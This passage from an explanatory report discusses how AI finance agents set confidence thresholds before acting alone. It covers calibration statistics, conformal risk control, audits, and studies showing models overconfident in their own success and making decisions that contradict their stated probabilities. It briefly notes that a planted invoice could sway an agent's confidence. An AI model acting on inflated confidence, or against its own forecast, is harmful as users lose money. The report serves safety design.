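| 99.1% | 0.93% | 320 | 510 | 670 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

A small sample with no errors is weak evidence that the error rate is low. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had a person check 25 answers that an automatic grader had marked correct. All 25 were correct, but Sánchez noted that an error rate of up to roughly 13% was still consistent with that result.

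These sample sizes are also minimums. An agent that fails 0.5% of the time is good enough for the $100 transfer, but it has only a 20% chance of getting through 320 cases without a failure. A provider that doesn't want to reject good agents needs a larger sample.

The cases used to check the forecasts have to be close to the action threshold. Ten thousand successful transfers at a forecast of 99.99% don't show whether a forecast of 99.2% is accurate. The cases also have to be independent. If 320 users work for the same employer and its payroll runs on time, their successes all depend on that one payroll run and count as a single test.

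Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, dealt with this problem in a simulation of agents that use software tools. Because actions within one task tend to fail together, the researchers kept only one action from each task. They then looked for the loosest threshold that would keep the average loss from unsupervised actions below a set limit, with 90% confidence. With 40,000 records, they couldn't certify any limit below about 1.4% of the maximum loss, even though the true average was under 0.5%. With 160,000 records, they could certify 0.9%. They needed far more than 320 cases because they compared 20 thresholds at once and used a formula that works for losses of any size but gives a loose upper bound when losses are rare. A provider that chooses one threshold in advance and only counts failures needs much less data.

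### Correcting the forecasts

A provider can correct a badly calibrated forecaster using held-out data, meaning past cases with known outcomes that the provider didn't use to build the forecaster. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) lists three standard methods. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve from the reported probabilities to the observed outcomes. Isotonic regression groups neighboring forecasts and replaces each with its group's success rate, so that a higher forecast never gets a lower result. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a single number, which pulls extreme probabilities towards the middle.

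For a yes-or-no forecast, temperature scaling divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant. A forecast of 99.5% has odds of 199 to 1, and a true rate of 95% has odds of 19 to 1, so correcting the first to the second takes a constant of about 1.8. With that correction, the agent has to report about 99.98% before its corrected forecast passes the 99.1% threshold.

Recalibration makes forecasts roughly right on average for cases like the held-out ones, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy for the few cases at the top of the scale, where the threshold is. If the highest group contains 200 successes and no failures, isotonic regression gives it a probability of 100%, although the true failure rate could be as high as 1.5%. A cautious provider would use 98.5% for that group, and the agent would not act.

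A correction that works on average can also hide errors that cancel out. Lin and colleagues had an agent answer 300 questions in several steps and estimate its chance of success after each step. At the first step its estimates were 17 percentage points too low on average, and by the sixth they were 32 points too high. A single isotonic correction reduced the overall calibration error from 12.5 points to 2.8, but it left the overconfidence at later steps almost unchanged.

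Calibrating the forecast for the whole action is also safer than calibrating it for each step. In a simulated household, Lin and colleagues found that multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave 49%, while the agent completed all 20 correctly 62% of the time, because success at one step made success at the next more likely. Multiplying was too pessimistic in that case, but it can be far too optimistic if the step forecasts are overconfident.

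### Conformal risk control

A provider can also choose the threshold directly from past results, without correcting the forecasts. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a method that keeps the expected loss on the next case at or below a chosen level, however bad the forecasts are. The method needs a set of rules ordered from bold to cautious, such as a list of thresholds, and a loss that has a maximum and never rises as the rule becomes more cautious.

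Let the loss be 1 if the agent makes a transfer that causes an overdraft, and 0 otherwise. The provider tries each threshold on n past cases and picks the lowest one for which

(overdrafts + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ the chosen level

The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the next case goes wrong. Suppose the provider has 1,000 past cases and wants a level of 0.5%.

| Threshold | Transfers made | Overdrafts caused | (Overdrafts + 1) / 1,001 | Failure rate among transfers |
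|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 700 | 9 | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| 99% | 500 | 6 | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| 99.5% | 300 | 4 | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| 99.9% | 100 | 0 | 0.1% | 0% |

The method picks a threshold of 99.5%. With fewer than 199 past cases, even a record with no errors would not be enough, and the agent would make no transfers.

The guarantee covers overdrafts per case considered, not per transfer. At the chosen threshold, 1.3% of the transfers fail, which is still too many for a user whose threshold is 99.1%. The provider can't apply the method to the last column instead, because those figures don't fall steadily as the threshold rises. The user's total cost has the same problem, since a more cautious agent causes fewer fees but misses more interest. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when losses don't fall steadily as the threshold rises, the basic method can miss its target by almost any amount.

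Two 2026 papers extend the method to these losses. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* gives a guarantee with an extra error term that shrinks as the number of cases grows. With four thresholds and 1,000 cases, that term is around four percentage points, ignoring a constant factor, so it would be much larger than a limit of 0.93%. The guarantee in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* depends on how much one additional case could change the chosen threshold.

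Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee is an average over both the past cases and the next one, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. A provider with an unlucky set of past cases can end up with a threshold that is too low. The average can also be safe while one group of users overdraws often.

The method also assumes that the past cases and the next one are exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order would make no difference to the statistics. Bank accounts can easily break this assumption:

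- **Changed pay dates.** An employer switches from weekly to monthly pay, so balances that used to recover every Friday now run low for weeks.
- **New users.** The provider calibrated the agent on salaried workers and then offers it to people with irregular income.
- **Chosen cases.** The provider calibrates on every possible transfer, but a language model then picks which ones to make. Zhang and colleagues warn that a limit on a whole set of actions doesn't cover a subset selected from it, because the harmful ones may be concentrated there.

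All three changes can also make a recalibrated forecast or a count of clean cases unreliable. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) relaxes the exchangeability assumption by giving more weight to the most relevant past cases. This can help with gradual change, but a provider that has never served people with irregular income has no relevant cases to weight.

### Language models' estimates of their own success

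The evidence is against skipping the statistics and directly using the language model's own stated probability of success, at least for high thresholds.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three tests of whether models can predict their own success. In the first, models predicted whether they would solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't.

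In the next test, the models received 512 sequences of nine contracts, each paying $1 for a correct program and charging $1 for a wrong one. Each model could solve half of the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable ones would earn an average of $0.50 per contract offered. The models saw the results as they went along and were told to learn from failures. GPT-4.1 stayed overconfident and made roughly no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts by the fifth one, and its profits rose, mainly because it took fewer risks, not because it got better at spotting the tasks it would fail. All the models were still overconfident after nine contracts. Their decisions were roughly consistent with their own estimates of success, so the main problem was the estimates.

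In the last test, which used 499 longer programming tasks, the models gave a new estimate after each step. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models that reason before answering did no better than the others.

In the contract test, an error lost as much as a success gained, so the right threshold was 50%. An account agent with a threshold of 99.1% can tolerate much less overconfidence. Newer models have still been overconfident in tests, though not all equally.

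| Test | Model | Average stated confidence | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing finished code | GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Reviewing finished code | Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Reviewing finished code | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |
| Finance questions, relevant files only | GPT-5.6-sol | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| Finance questions, relevant files only | Fable 5 | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| Finance questions, cluttered folder | GPT-5.6-sol | 98.4% | 81.4% |
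| Finance questions, cluttered folder | Fable 5 | 93.5% | 88.9% |

The code reviews come from *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which used 100 difficult programming tasks. Sánchez's finance results are based on 41 questions, each asked three times, and cover only answers that the model gave with at least 90% confidence. His grader marked some correct answers as wrong, so the true overconfidence is probably smaller.

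Fable 5 was well calibrated when it had only the relevant files, but even its most confident answers were right 95% of the time, below the 99.1% threshold for a $100 transfer. It did worse with the cluttered folder, which is closer to the mixture of emails, receipts and statements that an account agent has to read.

More capable models aren't necessarily better calibrated. Lin and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 66% for a smaller model on the same questions, but had twice the calibration error. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that leading models had no detectable advantage over small ones in a related ability, predicting their own behavior. Small models can be very poor at judging themselves. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) found that a model that runs on users' own devices stated about 99% confidence on average, but its confidence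 separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

Some of this miscalibration can be corrected. When Kaddour and colleagues told models to look for bugs instead of checking whether the code was correct, calibration error fell from 42 points to 30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 37 to 24 for Claude Opus 4.5. An account agent could likewise look for reasons a transfer might fail before it estimates the chance of success. Platt scaling cut the GPT model's error to one point. But Platt scaling can't improve discrimination, and that model was only slightly better than chance at telling good code from bad.

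Training can make a model's confidence more accurate. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) rewarded a small model for confidence that matched the final outcome of each task. In a simulated household, the model's calibration error fell from 42 points to below 12. It learned which tasks it would probably fail, but had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models have a well-calibrated internal signal of their accuracy, but their stated confidence doesn't match it. Reading that signal requires access to the model's internals, which a provider that rents its model from another company usually doesn't have.

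For savings transfers, the provider can get better probabilities from a forecaster built on bank records, which show which accounts went below zero. The language model's confidence can be one input among several. An outsider who can influence what the agent reads, for example by sending it an invoice, can also influence that confidence.

### Auditing the cases just above the threshold

After launch, the provider has to check whether the threshold works on real accounts. The share of all actions that failed is the obvious figure to report, but it can look good even when the threshold is bad. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 transfers of $100. For 9,000 of them, the forecast chance of success was far above the threshold, and five failed. For the other 1,000, it was just above the threshold, and 50 failed. The overall failure rate is 0.55%, below the 0.93% that the user's threshold allows. But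 5% of the transfers near the threshold failed, and the users lost $1,437 on those 1,000. They gained $1,357 from all 10,000 transfers, and would have gained about $2,793 if the agent had skipped the ones near the threshold.

The marginal error rate is the failure rate for actions just above the threshold. If this rate is e, the agent is in effect treating the loss from an error as (1 − e)/e times the gain from a success. At 5%, the ratio is 95 to 5, or 19.

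| Failure rate just above the threshold | Implied ratio of error to gain | What the $35 fee counts as |
|---|---|---|
| 0.93% | 106 | $35 |
| 2% | 49 | $16 |
| 5% | 19 | $6 |
| 10% | 9 | $3 |

The user's real ratio is 106, so an agent with a 5% marginal error rate acts as if a $35 fee were about $6. The provider may have set the threshold to suit its own share of the loss, or the forecasts may be overconfident. The agent's log can be used to tell which. If the agent reported a probability of 95% for these transfers, the threshold is too low, but if it reported 99.2%, the forecasts are overconfident and the provider should recalibrate them. An outside auditor therefore needs the forecast behind each action as well as the outcome.

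Detecting a bad threshold takes fewer cases than confirming a good one. For example, if the true marginal error rate were 0.93%, four or more failures in 100 transfers would happen only about 1.5% of the time.

The audit should also break the results down by account balance. The table shows illustrative results for 1,000 transfers just above the threshold.

| Balance before the transfer | Transfers | Overdrafts caused | Failure rate |
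|---|---|---|---|
| Under $500 | 150 | 8 | 5.3% |
| $500 to $2,000 | 350 | 1 | 0.3% |
| Over $2,000 | 500 | 0 | 0% |
| All accounts | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |

The agent passes overall, but its failure rate for users with the lowest balances is almost six times what their threshold would allow at $35 a failure. A failure often costs these users more than one fee, so their threshold should be even higher. The provider could recalibrate the forecasts for this group separately or stop making transfers from low balances. It should choose the groups before it looks at the results, because if it divides users in enough ways, some group will look bad by chance.

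### Replaying missed actions

An audit of completed actions can't show whether the agent is too cautious. For some actions the agent didn't take, the account history can show what would have happened. If the agent held back from a $100 transfer, the provider can subtract $100 from the lowest balance over the next 30 days. If the result is above zero, the transfer would have succeeded and the user missed out on $0.33. The same method shows whether an overdraft that followed a real transfer would have happened without it.

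Other missed actions leave much less evidence.

| Action the agent held back from | What the history can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Savings transfer | Whether the balance could have spared the money | Whether the user would have spent less after seeing a lower balance |
| Bill that may already be paid | Whether another payment went out, and whether a late fee followed | How much trouble a double payment would have caused |
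| Purchase | Whether the user later bought the item | Whether the seller would have delivered, or the user would have kept it |
| Suspicious invoice | Whether the user later paid it | Whether it was genuine, if nobody paid |
| Canceling a subscription | Whether the charges continued | Whether the user still wanted the service |

For actions it can't replay, the provider can ask a sample of users what they would have wanted. It could also let the agent take a few low-cost actions just below the threshold, with the provider refunding any losses. Users should agree to this first, since the agent would be acting on forecasts that fall below their own threshold.

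Replay also makes it much easier to collect enough cases. A provider can test a $100 transfer on old account histories before the agent has moved any money. One past month from each of 30,000 accounts gives 30,000 cases, although they aren't fully independent if many users share an employer or the same holiday expenses. The provider should test the forecaster on months left out of its training data, and give it only the information available on the day of each simulated transfer.

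### When to pause

Before launch, the provider should set a rule for stopping the agent, such as four failures in any batch of 100 transfers near the threshold. If the provider checks 50 batches, an agent that just meets the user's threshold has about a 52% chance of setting off at least one false alarm. False alarms are cheap for savings transfers, because pausing 1,000 transfers for a month costs users at most $330 in interest. Continuing with a 5% failure rate costs them $1,437. Pausing bill payments can cause late fees, so the agent should hand those decisions to the user instead of just stopping.

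Failure counts are also slow. An overdraft may come weeks after the transfer that caused it, and by then the agent may have made another month of transfers with the same fault. The provider therefore needs triggers that don't wait for outcomes, such as these:

- The agent's balance data are out of date.
- The share of forecasts above the threshold jumps suddenly.
- Many users' paychecks arrive on new dates.
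- The provider opens the service to a different kind of customer.
- The company that supplies the language model replaces it with a new version.

Refund requests can also give an early warning, as Hello Digit's could have done.

Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold again when calibration drifts outside a set range. After a pause, the provider can run the corrected forecaster on recent account histories and restart the agent when these new cases meet the same standard as before launch. If pay dates have changed, only cases from after the change should count towards the 320.

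## Whether language-model agents keep to a threshold

An accurate forecast and the right threshold protect the user only if the agent acts on them. A provider can put the error costs or the threshold in the agent's instructions and let the language model decide, or it can ask the model only for a probability and have ordinary code compare that with the threshold. Researchers have tested both designs on written cases, quiz questions and simulations, but not on live accounts.

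### The thresholds models use by default

A model given no information about the costs still acts on some cases and passes others to a person, so it behaves as if it had a threshold. *Act or Escalate?* measured this implicit threshold for eight models from four families. The models predicted four kinds of recorded human decisions: whether hotel guests would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether reviewers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. A fifth dataset, on moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, served as a secondary check.

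Each case took two turns. In the first, the model read the case and made a prediction, with a hint about how reliable that prediction would be (for example, that lenders approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700). In the second, it saw its prediction and chose to implement it or escalate. The researchers then fitted a straight line to the escalation rates at different levels of accuracy. The implicit threshold is the accuracy at which the line reaches a 50% escalation rate.

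If a wrong action costs R times as much as asking, the agent should act without asking when its probability of being right is above 1 − 1/R, so each implicit threshold corresponds to a cost ratio. The last column of the table shows how much a wrong action would have to cost to justify each threshold if a question costs $0.50.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of a wrong action |
|---|---|---|
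| GPT-5-mini | 53% | $1.06 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | $1.14 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | $2.63 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | $3.33 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | $5.56 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | $6.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | No finite cost |

A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model escalates more than half the time even when it is certain to be right. For a $35 overdraft fee, the right threshold is 98.6%, and six of the eight models would act alone well below it. Nobody had told the models the costs, so they weren't disobeying instructions. But a provider that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would lower its agent's threshold by 38 percentage points without changing its instructions.

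The researchers inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy by removing the hint and finding which hinted accuracy had produced the same escalation rate. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimate of 80% against an actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimates were up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments. The method assumes that a hint affects escalation only by changing the model's estimate of its accuracy, but a model might also escalate less just because it was given a number.

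### Stating the costs

As a remedy, the researchers told two of the models that a wrong action was four times as bad as escalating, which puts the right threshold at 75%. They also let the models reason for longer. The table gives the share of correct decisions to act or escalate.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
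| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen needed both changes to improve much. With extra reasoning alone, it made better predictions but escalated less, which cancelled the benefit. Even at its best, GPT-5-mini got about one decision in eight wrong. The runs with extra reasoning used only 50 cases per condition, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Larger and newer models follow stated costs better. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 5, two DeepSeek V4 models and GPT-5-mini on 1,248 descriptions of patients. They asked each model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate conversation, for a recommendation. They varied the stated cost of missing an emergency from 0.01 to 100 times the cost of an unnecessary referral, and worked out which cost ratio best explained each model's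 recommendations.

GPT-5.4 followed the stated cost ratios closely across most of the range, even with minimal reasoning. The DeepSeek models also did so with reasoning, but without it they hardly adjusted, and neither did GPT-5-mini. The two Claude models always adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extremes. Giving the models the threshold itself instead of the costs made little difference.

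The savings transfer is at one of those extremes, with a cost ratio of 106. If an agent adjusted only partway toward that ratio and acted as if it were 20, it would make transfers at 95.2% confidence instead of 99.1% and accept about five times as many failures as it should.

Failing to tell a model how bad each kind of error is may already have affected a real product. In an earlier test by other researchers, the consumer service ChatGPT Health sent only 48% of clear emergencies to an emergency department. Yamin and colleagues gave the same cases to GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind the service, and told it that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral. The share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. The missing information probably doesn't explain the whole failure, though. At the same rate of false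 alarms, the service caught fewer emergencies than it could have by using the model's own probabilities, and the researchers couldn't reproduce its exact setup.

### When the model judges its own answers

Models do much worse when they have to decide whether to trust their own answers. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, questions they could answer or decline. A correct answer earned one point, declining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost up to 100 points. With a 100-point penalty, a model should answer only if it is at least 99.0% confident, almost the same threshold as for the savings transfer. The models hardly ever declined, even on a benchmark where they got many answers wrong. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer changed almost nothing.

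*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposed writing the confidence threshold into a test's instructions to indicate when a guess was worthwhile. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 versions of four small open models. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% did not make them decline more often. At a threshold of 75%, however, adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed that share by less than one percentage point.

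To find out whether an agent follows a threshold, a provider has to change the threshold and see whether the agent's decisions change with it. An agent that declines 91% of doubtful transfers looks as if it is following a strict threshold, but it might decline just as many if the threshold were 50%. In Moon's tests without the extra line, up to 40% of a model's answers followed a pattern that no fixed belief could explain, such as declining a question at a low threshold and answering it at a higher one.

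Moon reports that in earlier work, four frontier models declined more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they still scored worse than if they had declined everything.

One possible reason models handle patients better than quiz questions is that referring a patient and sending them home are both ordinary answers, while declining a question goes against the models' strong tendency to answer. Consistent with this, two of Moon's larger models responded to the threshold when given the probability that an answer was right, but hardly at all when they had to judge their own answers. An account agent has to judge both the world, such as whether paying the rent will leave enough in checking, and its own work, such as whether it has read an invoice correctly.

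### Decisions that contradict the forecast

A model can also state a probability and then act against it. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* tested this with six small models with up to 12 billion parameters. The researchers turned records from 20 datasets into 200 short cases, such as a student who might drop out or a machine that might fail. They first asked the models for the probability of the event without mentioning any costs. Then they presented the same evidence with one of five pairs of costs, which put the right threshold between 9% and 91%. They described each pair in eight ways, for example as an insurance premium, a bet, or a choice between a flat fee and a payment that depended on the outcome.

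When the models answered without reasoning first, a quarter to a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had given in the same reply. Larger models did barely better. Stating the costs also shifted the probabilities by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points more than random variation would explain, although the evidence was the same. With step-by-step reasoning, the three best models made contradictory decisions 5–8% of the time, but the others still did so 15–50% of the time.

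Contradictions like these can cancel out the value of a perfect forecast. Suppose an agent correctly forecasts a 99.8% chance of success for 500 savings transfers and 95% for another 500. If it makes only the first 500, the users gain about $130. If it makes the wrong choice on one transfer in eight in each group, they gain about $20, and if it does so on one in four, they lose $82.

Larger models are more consistent, but their stated probabilities still don't fully account for what they do. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout for probabilities and decisions in four kinds of medical diagnosis. In every combination of model and task, the decision helped predict whether the patient was ill even after accounting for the stated probability, so the probability didn't contain all the model's information about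 the patient. Adding the decision reduced the error in predicting the illness by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 15% for Llama. In a simpler test of whether models bet in the same direction as their beliefs, Pal and colleagues also concluded that confidence and actions don't align.

Asking a model what threshold it uses doesn't help much either. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) asked the same models how they weighed missed illnesses, false alarms and passing a case on. Their answers matched only 24–60% of their decisions, while weightings inferred from their behavior matched 61–82%. An auditor should therefore infer an agent's threshold from its actions rather than its explanations.

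The gap can persist over a long task. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) put models in charge of a simulated supply chain. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly identified congestion at a port. Weeks later it had no stock, but it ordered nothing because it was counting 104 units in transit, including goods delayed by that congestion. An account agent could make the same mistake by noting that a paycheck is late and then counting it as money available for savings.

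### Training the model to follow the rule

Fine-tuning can teach a model the arithmetic. *Act or Escalate?* fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that took the accuracy from the hint, calculated the expected cost of acting and compared it with the cost of escalating. The trained model made the right decision in 98–100% of cases, including on film preferences, which were not in its training data. The cost ratios went up to 50 to 1, at which acting requires 98% confidence.

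Without the hint, the share of right decisions fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but training had not taught it to estimate the accuracy, so it made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%. This did little harm at high cost ratios, because an agent that puts its accuracy at 80% will escalate almost everything. At 4 to 1, where the 75% threshold was close to the made-up figures, only 48–68% of decisions were right.

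*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* used each model's own forecast, and the action that followed from it, as the training target. Of the models trained to reason step by step, the three strongest contradicted themselves in fewer than 2% of cases with familiar descriptions of the costs. Unfamiliar descriptions were harder. When training left out a whole type of payoff, such as bets and trading contracts, some models did worse than they had before training. A provider that trains its agent on overdraft fees shouldn't assume that the agent will handle a late fee or a cancellation charge correctly.

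Moon found that adding a single sentence can undo a model's trained caution. One model learned to answer or decline according to the threshold in its instructions. At a threshold of 75%, it answered 1% of questions. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered more than 93%. A version trained on more thresholds followed them better, but the same sentence still undid its caution. A harmless request for shorter messages could have the same effect on an account agent. The result comes from a small model with one kind of training, so it doesn't prove that training can't work. Still, a provider should repeat its tests whenever it edits the instructions.

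### Letting code apply the rule

When code compares a probability with a threshold, the decision is always consistent with the forecast, however someone words the request. The table compares this design with letting the model decide.

| Problem | The model decides | Code decides |
|---|---|---|
| The action contradicts the forecast | Often happens with small models | Cannot happen |
| Mentioning the costs changes the forecast | Can happen | Avoidable if the model never sees the costs |
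| The forecast is too confident | Causes wrong actions | Also causes them, but the provider can correct the forecast first |
| The model knows something that its probability leaves out | It can act on it | The code ignores it |
| Nobody has stated one of the costs | The model may guess | The code can refuse to run |
| The agent doesn't treat an action as a decision | It acts unchecked | It acts unchecked unless the payment software requires a forecast |

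Wang and colleagues compared the two designs directly by having a simple rule decide whether to answer, based on the confidence each model had stated. On the hardest questions, with penalties of ten points or more, all ten models scored better this way. GPT-5-mini's average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. Every model still scored below zero, the score for declining every question. The rule was correct, but it didn't work well because the models were overconfident.

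Correcting the probabilities first helps, as long as the new cases resemble the old ones. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained a separate checker to estimate whether each of Qwen3-14B's answers was right, and released only the answers that passed the threshold. The checker released more answers than a filter based on the original model's corrected confidence (31% instead of 20%), and a smaller share of them were wrong (14.5% instead of 23%). On a second set of questions, the system did worse than declining everything. Training the model itself to decide when to answer produced no consistent improvement. Moon's external threshold also worked poorly when he calibrated it on one set of questions and applied it to another.

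An error rate of 14.5% is about 16 times too high for a savings agent, so the code would instead need probabilities from a forecaster built on bank records.

The model shouldn't see the costs or the threshold when it gives its forecast, since mentioning costs can change the answer. Yamin and colleagues asked for probabilities in a separate conversation for this reason. The code should also limit how often the agent can request a forecast. If one in ten estimates for a doubtful transfer comes out above 99.1%, an agent that can request ten has a 65% chance of getting at least one that passes. Averaging a fixed number of estimates would prevent this.

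A compromise is to give the model a probability and let it make the decision. In Yamin and colleagues' experiments on diagnosis, GPT-5 with high reasoning made decisions consistent with a single set of costs 75% of the time on its own and 99–100% of the time when given a probability. But that set did not necessarily match the costs the user would want. Supplying a probability also made the models less willing to pass a case on, so an account agent with this design might ask the user less often than it should.

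Code has the opposite weakness, because it uses only the number it receives. If an email says the user has lost their job and the agent's forecast doesn't reflect this, the code will approve the transfer. The model should therefore be able to stop an action the code has approved, but not approve one the code has blocked. If it stops a bill payment, it should ask the user.

### Missing costs and unnoticed decisions

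Neither design can choose a threshold if nobody has said what a mistake costs. In half of the cases in one test, *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence of the same length, such as one about how many minutes an intervention would take. When untrained models answered directly, they correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in only 11–43% of cases. Training raised this to at least 93% for five of the six models and 85% for the other. The models trained to spot missing costs still made the wrong decision in 12–27% of the cases where both costs were present.

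The researchers therefore split the work. One trained model checked whether both costs were given and stopped if either was missing. It passed complete cases to a second model trained only to make the decision. This routed system got the whole task right in 88–99% of cases for five of the six models. An account agent could use a language model to find the late fee in a contract and code to make the decision.

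Code can mishandle a missing cost too. If the late fee on a bill is blank and the software reads it as $0, the formula gives a threshold of 100% and the agent will practically never pay the bill. If the overdraft fee is blank, the threshold is 0% and the agent will make every transfer. The software should ask for the missing cost instead. It also needs current figures, because code with last year's overdraft fee will keep applying last year's threshold.

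An agent can also take an action without treating it as a decision. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) lists the "invisibility of the decision to proceed" among the properties that make agents' failures hard to manage. In most of the tests above, the researchers asked the model outright whether to act. An agent working on a long task isn't asked this, and it may update a saved payee or accept a seller's new price as a routine step, without estimating the chance that this is a mistake.

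The provider can deal with this by putting the check in the payment software, which would reject any transfer without a forecast. The same check should cover steps that don't move money but determine where it goes, such as changing a payee's bank details.

Checking an agent's proposed actions doesn't catch the actions it never proposes. In the *STOCKTAKE* runs where freight prices spiked, GPT-5.4 failed to lock in its shipping rates 87% of the time, even though it mentioned the spikes in its explanations. If an account agent forgets a bill, it sends nothing to the payment software, so the software has nothing to check. Ordinary code can list the bills due each week and require the agent to decide whether to pay, ask or hold back for each one.
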